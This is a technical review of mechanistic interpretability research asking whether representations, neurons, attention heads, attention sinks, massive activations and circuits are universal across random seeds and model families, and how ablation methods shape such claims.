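$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big) = \mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

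where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the operation that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$.

In addition on a 12-hour clock, for example, one representation turns each hour into a rotation of 30 degrees. For the sum 9 + 5, a candidate answer $c$ scores $2\cos(30° \times (14 - c))$, which is 2 for two o'clock and 1.73 for three o'clock. In another representation, which uses 150 degrees per hour, two o'clock still scores 2 but three o'clock scores −1.73. Both representations score the right answer highest, but their internal numbers differ.

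The representations a network learned depended on its random seed. Fifty networks trained on rearrangements of five objects most often learned two representations each, but some learned more. Two of the available representations were especially common, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. This variation is the main evidence Chughtai and colleagues have for favoring weak universality over strong.

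In their ablations of feed-forward networks trained on this group, removing the parts that compute $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from about 0.00001 to 11.7, averaged over four seeds. The algorithm therefore plays the same causal role in these networks, but its parts are not equally important. In the network they studied most closely, removing a four-dimensional representation raised the loss to 7.55, while removing a one-dimensional representation raised it only to 0.0009. They give this comparison for only one network, so it does not show whether a representation matters equally in every network that learns it.

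### Neurons and heads with counterparts

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward step, in GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose output correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. With thousands of candidates, some correlation will occur by chance. They therefore repeated the search after mixing each layer's neurons with a random matrix, and subtracted the result:

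$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other models, $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation and $\bar\rho$ is the correlation after mixing. They call a neuron universal if this excess is above 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small. Many of the neurons that passed respond to something recognisable, such as a particular letter, a comma just before the current token, or medical text.

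Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that control attention sinks. They tested this in only one of the five GPT2-medium models, by deleting a neuron's contribution to the input of a head in the next layer. The head then attended less to the BOS token and produced a larger output. In that model's median head, the average output vector for other tokens is 19.4 times as long as the one for BOS, so most heads seem to have a no-op sink.

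Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when universal neurons emerge. In GPT2-small, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% halfway through and 5.71% at three quarters. Over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% did in the last two layers.

Nandan and colleagues also set all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. This comparison is hard to interpret because they describe removing all the non-universal neurons, which make up about 95% of the total, and a model is unlikely to work normally without them. They may have used a smaller control group, but they do not give its size.

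Neither study tests whether matched neurons have the same effects. Later layers can use two neurons differently even when both respond to the same text. The closest evidence is from output weights in the five GPT2-medium models. In all five, neurons that promote a particular set of tokens become common after the halfway point, and neurons that suppress a particular set become common near the end. This pattern describes whole layers rather than pairs of neurons. Researchers could test the pairs by ablating each neuron in its own model and checking whether the loss rises on the same tokens.

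Attention heads also vary between seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by the cosine similarity of their attention weights on the same prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention sinks could make heads seem more alike than they are. For example, if two heads both give the first token 80% of their attention and each gives the other 20% to a different token, their similarity is still 0.94.

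Bali and colleagues also report that in deeper layers, the heads that vary most between seeds tend to matter more than other heads in the same layer. A circuit found in one model may therefore depend on heads with no close counterpart in another. When a head develops may vary less between seeds. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that attention to the previous token began to change at about 1,000 training steps in every seed of Pythia-14M.

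### Two rules for bracket sequences

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests what similar heads do in small transformers that judge bracket sequences as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a sequence is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nested rule, the closing brackets must also not outnumber the opening ones at any point along the sequence.

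Every training sequence satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 sequences with equal counts but incorrect nesting, such as `())(`. They counted "false" as the correct answer, so a model that follows the nested rule would score 100% and one that follows the equal-count rule would score 0%.

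They trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four heads per layer and three levels of weight decay. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 models by pairing each of five sets of starting weights with each of three data orders. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or only the data order moved test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. No single-layer model learned the nested rule, so the comparison of heads covers only the 180 models with two or three layers.

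### How similar the heads look

The models output their answer at an end token, so Li and colleagues examined attention from that token. They call a bracket a violation if the sequence up to and including it has more closing brackets than opening ones. In `())(`, the third bracket is a violation because the first three brackets include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

They found two types of head that separate violations from other brackets. A violation-detecting head always attends more to the violations. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the last bracket is a violation, and to the other brackets if it is not. The table applies these definitions to three short sequences.

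| Sequence | Kind of data | Violations | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | Training | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| `())(((` | Training | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| `())(` | Test | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 4 |

The two types look identical on the first sequence and opposite on the other two. They always look opposite on the test data, because a sequence with equal counts cannot end in a violation.

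Both types are associated with the nested rule. Of the models with at least one such head on training-type data, 96% gave the nested answer on most test sequences. Only 68% of the models that mostly gave nested answers had such a head, so some models follow the rule without one. Among the models with these heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

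### Opposite effects of ablation

Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all tokens up to its own position, which removes any pattern in the attention. In models with violation-detecting heads, accuracy on the test sequences fell, as expected if the heads help apply the nested rule. In models with sign-matching heads, accuracy rose, so the attention had been counteracting the rule that those models tended to follow. Accuracy changed in the same directions when they used each head's average attention pattern or ablated one head at a time, although single heads had smaller effects.

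The ablation lowered accuracy on data like the training data by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only on that kind of data could have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

However, the opposite effects depend on classifying heads by their attention on the test sequences, where the two types attend to opposite brackets. When Li and colleagues classify heads by their attention on training-type data instead, ablating either type tends to lower test accuracy. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on training-type data switch to attending to violations on the test data. The experiment is therefore not a clean case of identical structures with opposite roles, because the heads with opposite effects on the test sequences also attend differently on those sequences, even if they look alike on other inputs.

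Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either side effects of learning the nested rule or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar data. A malfunction could occur if later layers learn to treat the head's output as evidence of correct nesting. On a correctly nested sequence, the head attends to brackets that are not violations. On `())(`, it attends to the same kind of brackets and largely ignores the violation, so its output would wrongly indicate correct nesting. Equal attention would give the violation more weight. No one has tested this explanation.

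Factors other than chance may also contribute to the difference. The comparison pools models with different depths and levels of weight decay, and sign-matching heads are more common in models trained with weight decay. Comparing the two types within one group of 15 models would avoid this problem, if enough of those models had each type.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of the random seed. Li and colleagues studied 79 six-layer models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their seeds. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". In 59 models, an early head attended to the correct verb on data like the training data, and these models were more likely to follow the correct rule. But ablating such heads changed average accuracy by less than one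 percentage point, and no reversal appeared. Li and colleagues therefore treat the bracket result as proof that a reversal can happen, not as a general pattern.

### Whether the differences are only rotations

McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained networks compute the same function in different coordinates. For example, one network might store two features along the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, while another stores them along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$. An input with feature strengths of 2 and 1 then gives the vector $(2, 1)$ in the first network and $(0.4, 2.2)$ in the second. A single rotation converts every vector in the first network into the corresponding vector in the second.

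McCann fits this rotation from one batch of text. If the rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two networks' residual-stream vectors for the same tokens, with the averages subtracted, the rotation is

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|A_2 O - A_1\|_F.$$

McCann tested this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into features and rebuild the vectors from those features. An autoencoder trained on one seed should also rebuild the vectors of another if both have the same features in the same coordinates. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the vectors. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always using the average vector. The table covers a two-layer bracket model and nine seeds of Pythia-70m.

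| Measurement between seeds | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, no rotation | Below 0 at all internal points | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance, rotated | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of matching features, no rotation | 0.03 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Correlation of matching features, rotated | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Rotation clearly removes much of the apparent difference, but less than the explained variance suggests. In the bracket model, the same autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and covariance as the real vectors. A high value therefore requires little more than a match in average and covariance. The correlations are a better test of whether the same features are active on the same tokens, and they remain far from 1 after rotation.

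Ablation gives stronger evidence against a full match. McCann aligned four bracket models with a fifth and compared the effects of removing each of ten components. The effects correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, although the models' predictions were nearly identical. Rotating the residual stream cannot explain the low correlations, because it changes the coordinates of a head's output but not the effect of removing the head. Either the models divide the computation differently among their components, or the alignment paired some components wrongly.

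The rotation argument also does not explain the other differences between seeds. Neuron outputs and attention weights do not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so a rotation cannot create more matching neurons or make two heads attend to the same tokens. It also cannot turn a model that follows the equal-count rule into one that follows the nested rule.

The strongest test of shared causal roles would be to take a vector that changes one model's behaviour, rotate it and add it to another model. McCann recommends this test but reports results only for vectors added without rotation. In Pythia-70m, the unrotated vectors changed the predictions of models trained from other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's.

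### Sinks and massive activations across seeds

A completely random rotation is also hard to reconcile with massive activations, which occur in a few specific coordinates. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this alignment with specific coordinates to Adam, a common training method that scales the update to each weight separately. McCann found that the rotations between Pythia-70m seeds were statistically indistinguishable from random, but the tests combined all 512 coordinates and could easily miss a nonrandom relationship between two or three of them.

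McClendon and colleagues did compare massive activations across seeds. The table lists the three largest coordinates at the sink token.

| Model | Seed | Three largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 51 million parameters | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51 million parameters | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

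The three Pythia seeds have no sink-carrying coordinate in common. They also differ in how many coordinates carry the sink, the layer where those coordinates appear, and the position of the sink token. Within a run, however, these coordinates are set early in training. In the default Pythia-410m run, the three that carry the sink at the end of training were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

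McClendon and colleagues tested the causal role of these coordinates only in the default run, at step 16,000. Zeroing one of the three throughout the model lowered average attention to the first token by 0.004 to 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of their separate effects. The coordinates therefore partly compensate for one another in that run, but it is unknown whether they do so in the runs with other seeds.

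The strength of the sink can also depend on the random seed. Rizwan and colleagues trained one of their very small models from three seeds, and the first token received 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of the attention. Training the models to predict only the final answer almost eliminated the sink and removed most of this variation, with shares of 5.1%, 4.6% and 5.0%. Training lasted only 1,500 steps, so the seed with the weak sink might have developed a stronger one later.

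Both studies compare only the form of the structures across seeds. No published study appears to have removed sinks or massive activations from several seeds of the same model and compared the effects. The Pythia seeds are public, so researchers could do this without training new models. They could zero the massive activations in each seed, then separately zero the sink's value vectors, and compare the rise in loss. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the variation between model families is due to their designs and how much to chance.

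## What a universality claim should be about

Removing the same structure from two models can do very different amounts of damage even if the structure has the same function in both, because the damage also depends on what else the models contain and on how the experimenter removes the structure. Before asking whether a structure is universal, researchers need to decide whether they mean its form, its causal role or something more abstract.

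### When unequal damage shows a different function

Suppose two models each have an attention head that would add 5 units of unwanted output if a sink didn't cancel it. The second model also has a spare component that can cancel the same output.

| Components removed | Unwanted output, first model | Unwanted output, second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sink | 5 | 0 |
| Sink and spare component | 5 | 5 |

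The sink does the same job in both models, but removing only the sink would suggest that it matters in just one. Interactions like this occur in real models, as the paired feed-forward rows in DNABERT-2 and SmolLM2 showed.

Training can also change how much a model depends on a structure while barely changing its performance. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B twice on the same instructions. In one run, they randomly switched off the weights that create massive activations, less often as training went on. The two models averaged 76.1% and 76.4% on five tests. When the researchers zeroed the most important of those weights, the ordinary model fell to 40.3% and the other to 72.7%. Another component may have taken over the role, or the model may no longer have needed it. The benefit was much smaller with another fine-tuning method, with scores of 40.4% and 47.7% after zeroing.

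Which tasks suffer when a component is removed is better evidence of its function than how much they suffer. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy an earlier token or give an answer it had memorised in training. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing the attention heads above the first layer impaired copying but spared the memorised answers. Removing the feed-forward steps in the same layers did the reverse. General damage would have impaired both, so this is good evidence that the two sets of components have different functions.

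### How the ablation method changes the result

In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues asked whether Pythia models use different circuits for common and rare words. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D" and some other words, a model given "A B C" should predict "D". An algorithm deleted connections between components one at a time and kept only those whose removal clearly changed the output. It produced 75 circuits from five models, for words in four frequency bands and a mixed control group.

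In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits for different groups of words shared about 37% of their connections on average, and two circuits for the same group shared only about 39%. So most of the variation that made the circuits look specialised came from the search used to find them. In every model but the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five groups recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

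Makou and colleagues then tested the connections that appeared for only one group. They added these to the core that all the groups shared, and compared the gain in accuracy on that group with the average gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other groups}}{\text{gain on the group where the connections were found}}.$$

A value of 1 means the connections help all groups equally, and a value near zero means they are specialised. The table shows the gains under three ablation methods. A gain of 0.1 is 10 percentage points of accuracy.

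| Model | Ablation of everything outside the circuit | Gain on own group | Gain on other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Resample | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-160m | Zero | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Pythia-160m | Mean | 0.401 | 0.386 |
| Pythia-1.4b | Resample | 0.756 | 0.733 |
| Pythia-1.4b | Zero | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Pythia-1.4b | Mean | 0.141 | 0.093 |

Under resample ablation, all five models had a small but statistically significant advantage on the group where the connections were found. The advantage vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues attribute it to the resampling method.

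That conclusion is too strong. In Pythia-1.4b, the advantage under mean ablation is not significant, but it is about twice as large as under resampling. The larger models barely work under zero ablation, so no advantage could show. The best evidence for the conclusion is Pythia-160m, which still gains accuracy under zero ablation but gains equally on all groups. Discussing a second task, on grammar, Makou and colleagues rightly warn that a result that is significant under one method and not under another does not prove that the methods disagree.

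The choice of method can also make models look different from each other. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation to build circuits for the docstring task. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. A researcher who used only mean ablation might conclude that the two Llama models solve the task differently.

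Other experimental choices matter too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which the search visits the heads within each layer produces substantially different circuits. Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's score depends on whether the experimenter keeps only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of the selected components. Keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of the shared core in Pythia-1.4b by 85 percentage points.

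### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

Similar damage also doesn't prove that two components have the same function. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied Mamba, a language model that carries a compressed state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. A gate controls how strongly each token overwrites that state. The gate opens unusually wide at boundary tokens such as BOS and line breaks, a pattern they call a "state sink".

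They used two methods to find the responsible heads in Mamba-2. One found specialist heads, whose gates respond to BOS but not to other boundary tokens. The other took the heads with the highest activations. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. A random set of 254 heads would also include about 13 specialists, since specialists make up about 5% of the model's heads.

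Jiang and Zhang then suppressed the output of each set and measured how much more the loss rose than when they suppressed the same number of random heads. A negative value means that suppressing the set did less harm than suppressing random heads.

| Model and predictions scored | Specialist heads | Most active heads | Specialists, shared heads excluded | Most active, shared heads excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
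| 1.3B, first tokens after BOS | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first tokens after BOS | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In the larger model, removing either of two nearly separate sets of heads had comparable effects, so neither search had found the only heads that matter. But the shared heads explain part of this result. For tokens just after BOS, removing the most active heads did no more harm than removing random ones once the 13 shared heads were excluded. Only one of the four rows still showed harm from removing each of the two sets without the shared heads.

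The large losses suggest that the model needs heads from both sets, and that each search found part of a larger circuit. If the two sets were alternative versions of the same circuit, each could replace the other, and removing just one should do little harm. Jiang and Zhang also suggest that the work is spread over overlapping sets of heads. They recommend running a second, different search and ablating the heads that only one of the two searches found.

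The effect also depends on which part of a head the experimenter changes. Altering the gate signal that identified the specialists changed the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. Part of this difference may come from the method, because a learned constant kept the gate partly open when Jiang and Zhang set its input signal to zero. Even so, the signal that makes a state sink visible seems to account for little of these heads' importance. The heads are clearly important for retrieval, because the 2.7B model found a fact hidden in a long text in all 30 trials when intact and in none without the specialists.

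Mamba-1 and Pythia did not show this split between overlapping sets of heads. In Mamba-2, many channels share one gate. Jiang and Zhang suggest that this sharing spreads the computation over more heads, but the models also differ in other ways.

### Why Mistral can lose its BOS token

Mistral-7B predicts text slightly better without its BOS token, but setting its massive activations to zero ruins its predictions. These results seem contradictory because those activations normally occur at the BOS token.

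Oh and colleagues found a possible explanation when they moved the BOS token around in a short text.

| Position of the BOS token | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| Absent | First full stop |
| At the start | BOS |
| After the first full stop | First full stop and BOS |

The massive activations therefore move to the first full stop when there is no BOS token. The last row suggests that the full stop is a fallback, used only when no earlier token has massive activations. There, the BOS token comes after the full stop, and the causal mask prevents the full stop from attending to it, so the full stop develops massive activations as if BOS were absent. Sun and colleagues found a similar shift in Mixtral, a related model, where adding a BOS token moved some of the massive activations to that token. Adding one did not move the massive activations in two LLaMA-2 models.

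If this explanation is right, zeroing massive activations should still ruin the model's predictions when BOS is absent, and Owen and colleagues found that it does. Mistral therefore depends on the structure but not on the token that usually carries it. Without BOS, the model can build the structure elsewhere, but zeroing the activations destroys them after they have formed, when later layers may be unable to rebuild them.

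The slight improvement without BOS may also occur only on short texts. Peng and colleagues measured it on texts of at most 64 tokens. On texts of 4,096 tokens, Owen and colleagues found almost the same perplexity with BOS (4.99) as without it (5.00).

The explanation still has gaps. Oh and colleagues show the shift in only one text, and the large studies of Mistral's sink did not check whether attention moves to the first full stop. Without BOS, tokens before the first full stop also have no other sink, unless a minor word such as "of" provides one. If Mistral needs a sink there too, removing BOS should make its predictions worse up to the first full stop, which researchers could check by comparing the loss before and after that full stop.

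Not every model has a fallback when the BOS token is removed. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS also have a sink on it, but unlike Mistral, they need the token. An experiment that removes a token therefore cannot be compared directly with one that removes a structure. It is also unclear whether the full stop in Mistral plays the same causal role as BOS. Comparing the value vectors at the two tokens would be a useful first step.

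### Universality of form

The simplest universality claim is that the same recognisable structure appears in many models. Anyone can test this by recording a model's activations, and one counterexample refutes a claim about all models. Even the most common structures are missing from some models. OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations, and Oh and colleagues report no attention sinks in the Gemma-2 models.

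For some purposes, only a structure's form matters. For example, the activations in Gemma 3 are too large for a common 16-bit format, which can make the model's calculations fail. An engineer who wants to store or run the model in fewer bits needs to know how large these values are and where they occur, whatever their function.

The main objection is that a structure's form does not predict what happens when someone changes the structure. For example, training with an explicit bias shrank the massive activations in GPT-2 but not in a LLaMA model. Owen and colleagues found that this training made both models worse on tests.

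Similar representations do not guarantee similar predictions either. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. Earlier researchers had argued that such models become nearly interchangeable. On ImageNet, more robust models had more similar internal vectors by four measures, although this trend did not clearly hold on two other datasets. But the models' predictions agreed less as robustness increased.

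Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which converts the internal vectors into a class. Retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike. Two models can therefore compute different things from very similar internal vectors.

### Universality of function

A claim about a structure's function is more useful for explaining a model or making it safer than a claim about its appearance. Barez and colleagues describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internal computations to evaluate, predict and control its behaviour. Someone who wants to control a new model by disabling a structure needs to know the structure's causal role in that model, and they cannot establish this from its resemblance to a structure in another model.

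The drawback is cost. Someone has to intervene on every model, use more than one replacement value and look for backups. Cheaper measurements can narrow the search. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared how active a feed-forward unit is with how much it contributes to its layer's output. If unit $j$ adds the vector $u_j$ and all the units together add $m = \sum_j u_j$, its contribution is approximately

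$$\nu_j = \frac{u_j \cdot m}{\|m\|^2}.$$

For example, if one unit adds $(4, 0)$ and another adds $(0, 3)$, their contributions are 16/25 and 9/25. A very active unit can still contribute little if its output weights are small.

Wang and colleagues studied units associated with repetitive text and with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions, in 23 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Descriptions based on contribution had a more consistent core across the models, while those based on activation differed more between families. This suggests that function may sometimes be more universal than form. However, a large contribution to one layer's output may not have a large effect on the model's answer. They also aligned the models with a method that searches for the most correlated combinations of features, which can make models look more alike than they are.

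### Requiring both form and function

On the strictest view, a structure is universal only if it has the same form and function in every model. Only this version would let a researcher recognise a structure in a new model and know at once what it does. Olah and colleagues needed something like it for their imagined periodic table of features.

The best candidate for a universality claim is the circuit for copying repeated sequences. Previous-token heads attend to the immediately preceding token, and induction heads use their output to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the same text. Makou and colleagues found that previous-token heads were overrepresented in the shared core of all five Pythia models. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. But the five models come from one family and were trained on the same text.

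Heads with the same attention pattern can have very different effects in models from different families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion parameters for each token. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is "Anna". Xu picked out heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with averages. In the table, name-mover heads attend to the correct name and S-Inhibition heads attend to the repeated one. The first row gives each model's accuracy, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

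| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Ablating the previous-token heads almost destroys the ability in Pythia but improves accuracy in OLMo and OLMoE. A backup mechanism could explain why ablation has no effect, but not why it improves accuracy, so the improvement is stronger evidence of different roles than unequal damage would be. The OLMoE result is harder to interpret because the intact model often predicts a word that is not a name. Ablation may make those words less likely without changing how the model chooses between the names.

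### One capability with different circuits

The same table shows the reverse problem. All three models prefer the correct name to the repeated one in over 99% of the sentences, but a different type of head matters most in each. It would therefore be wrong to claim that one universal circuit performs this task, even though all three models can do it.

The models may still have more in common than the largest effects suggest. When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-Inhibition heads in Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. Pythia therefore seems to have a second route in its later layers that resembles OLMo's main route. The two models may differ partly in how much they depend on each route.

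Xu ran similar tests on three other tasks: choosing a later year, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model shared both the most important type of head and a comparable effect from it. Some shared the type but differed in its effect. Previous-token heads had the largest effect in OLMoE on all three of these tasks and in Pythia on the task with names.

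### One function, several implementations

These results suggest the looser claim that models share an abstract function but perform it in different ways. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the goal, the algorithmic level describes the steps and representations, and the implementation level describes the physical machinery. Xu's models share a goal at the computational level but probably differ in some of their steps.

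Makou and colleagues make a related comparison with degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts can perform the same function. Sinks and attention gates are the best example here, since both can switch heads off. A claim about switching heads off would still hold if models stopped having sinks.

The weakness of this position is that a loose enough description makes almost any two models count as the same. All language models predict the next token, but this does not explain how any of them works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match a model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. By that standard, a shared goal gives researchers something to look for in a new model, but they must still explain how that model achieves it.

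An abstract function is therefore useful only if an experiment could show that it is absent. If a component suppresses certain heads, for example, removing it should increase the output those heads add to tokens where it is not needed. Researchers should also be prepared to find no function. Makou and colleagues compare the connections found for only one group of words to spandrels, which in biology are by-products that evolution did not select for. The massive activations in OPT-6.7B could likewise be a by-product of training, since zeroing them does no measurable harm.

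### Stating a claim in parts

No single one of these positions suits every purpose, so it is more informative to report form, building circuit, role and dependence separately. Each needs its own list of tested models, because researchers have usually looked for a structure in far more models than they have experimented on. For massive activations in language models, such a claim might look like this:

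| Part of the claim | Finding | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A few values above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, in a few fixed coordinates on a few tokens | Present in 17 of the 18 models that Owen and colleagues tested |
| Building circuit | One or two early feed-forward steps create them | Several LLaMA and Qwen models; they build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT |
| Role | Needed to form attention sinks in one model but not in another | LLaMA3 8B (needed) and Pythia 410M (not needed) |
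| Dependence, zero ablation | Perplexity on WikiText ranges from unchanged to more than 10²⁴ | The same 17 models, with BOS |
| Dependence, mean ablation | Perplexity on WikiText hardly changes | The same 17 models, with BOS |

There is much less evidence for a shared role than for a shared form. Someone examining a new LLaMA-style model could reasonably expect to find massive activations and an early feed-forward step that creates them, but could only guess at their role or the damage from removing them. Repeating the experiment behind the role row on the 17 models would show whether the models that tolerate zeroing are also the ones that can form sinks without massive activations.
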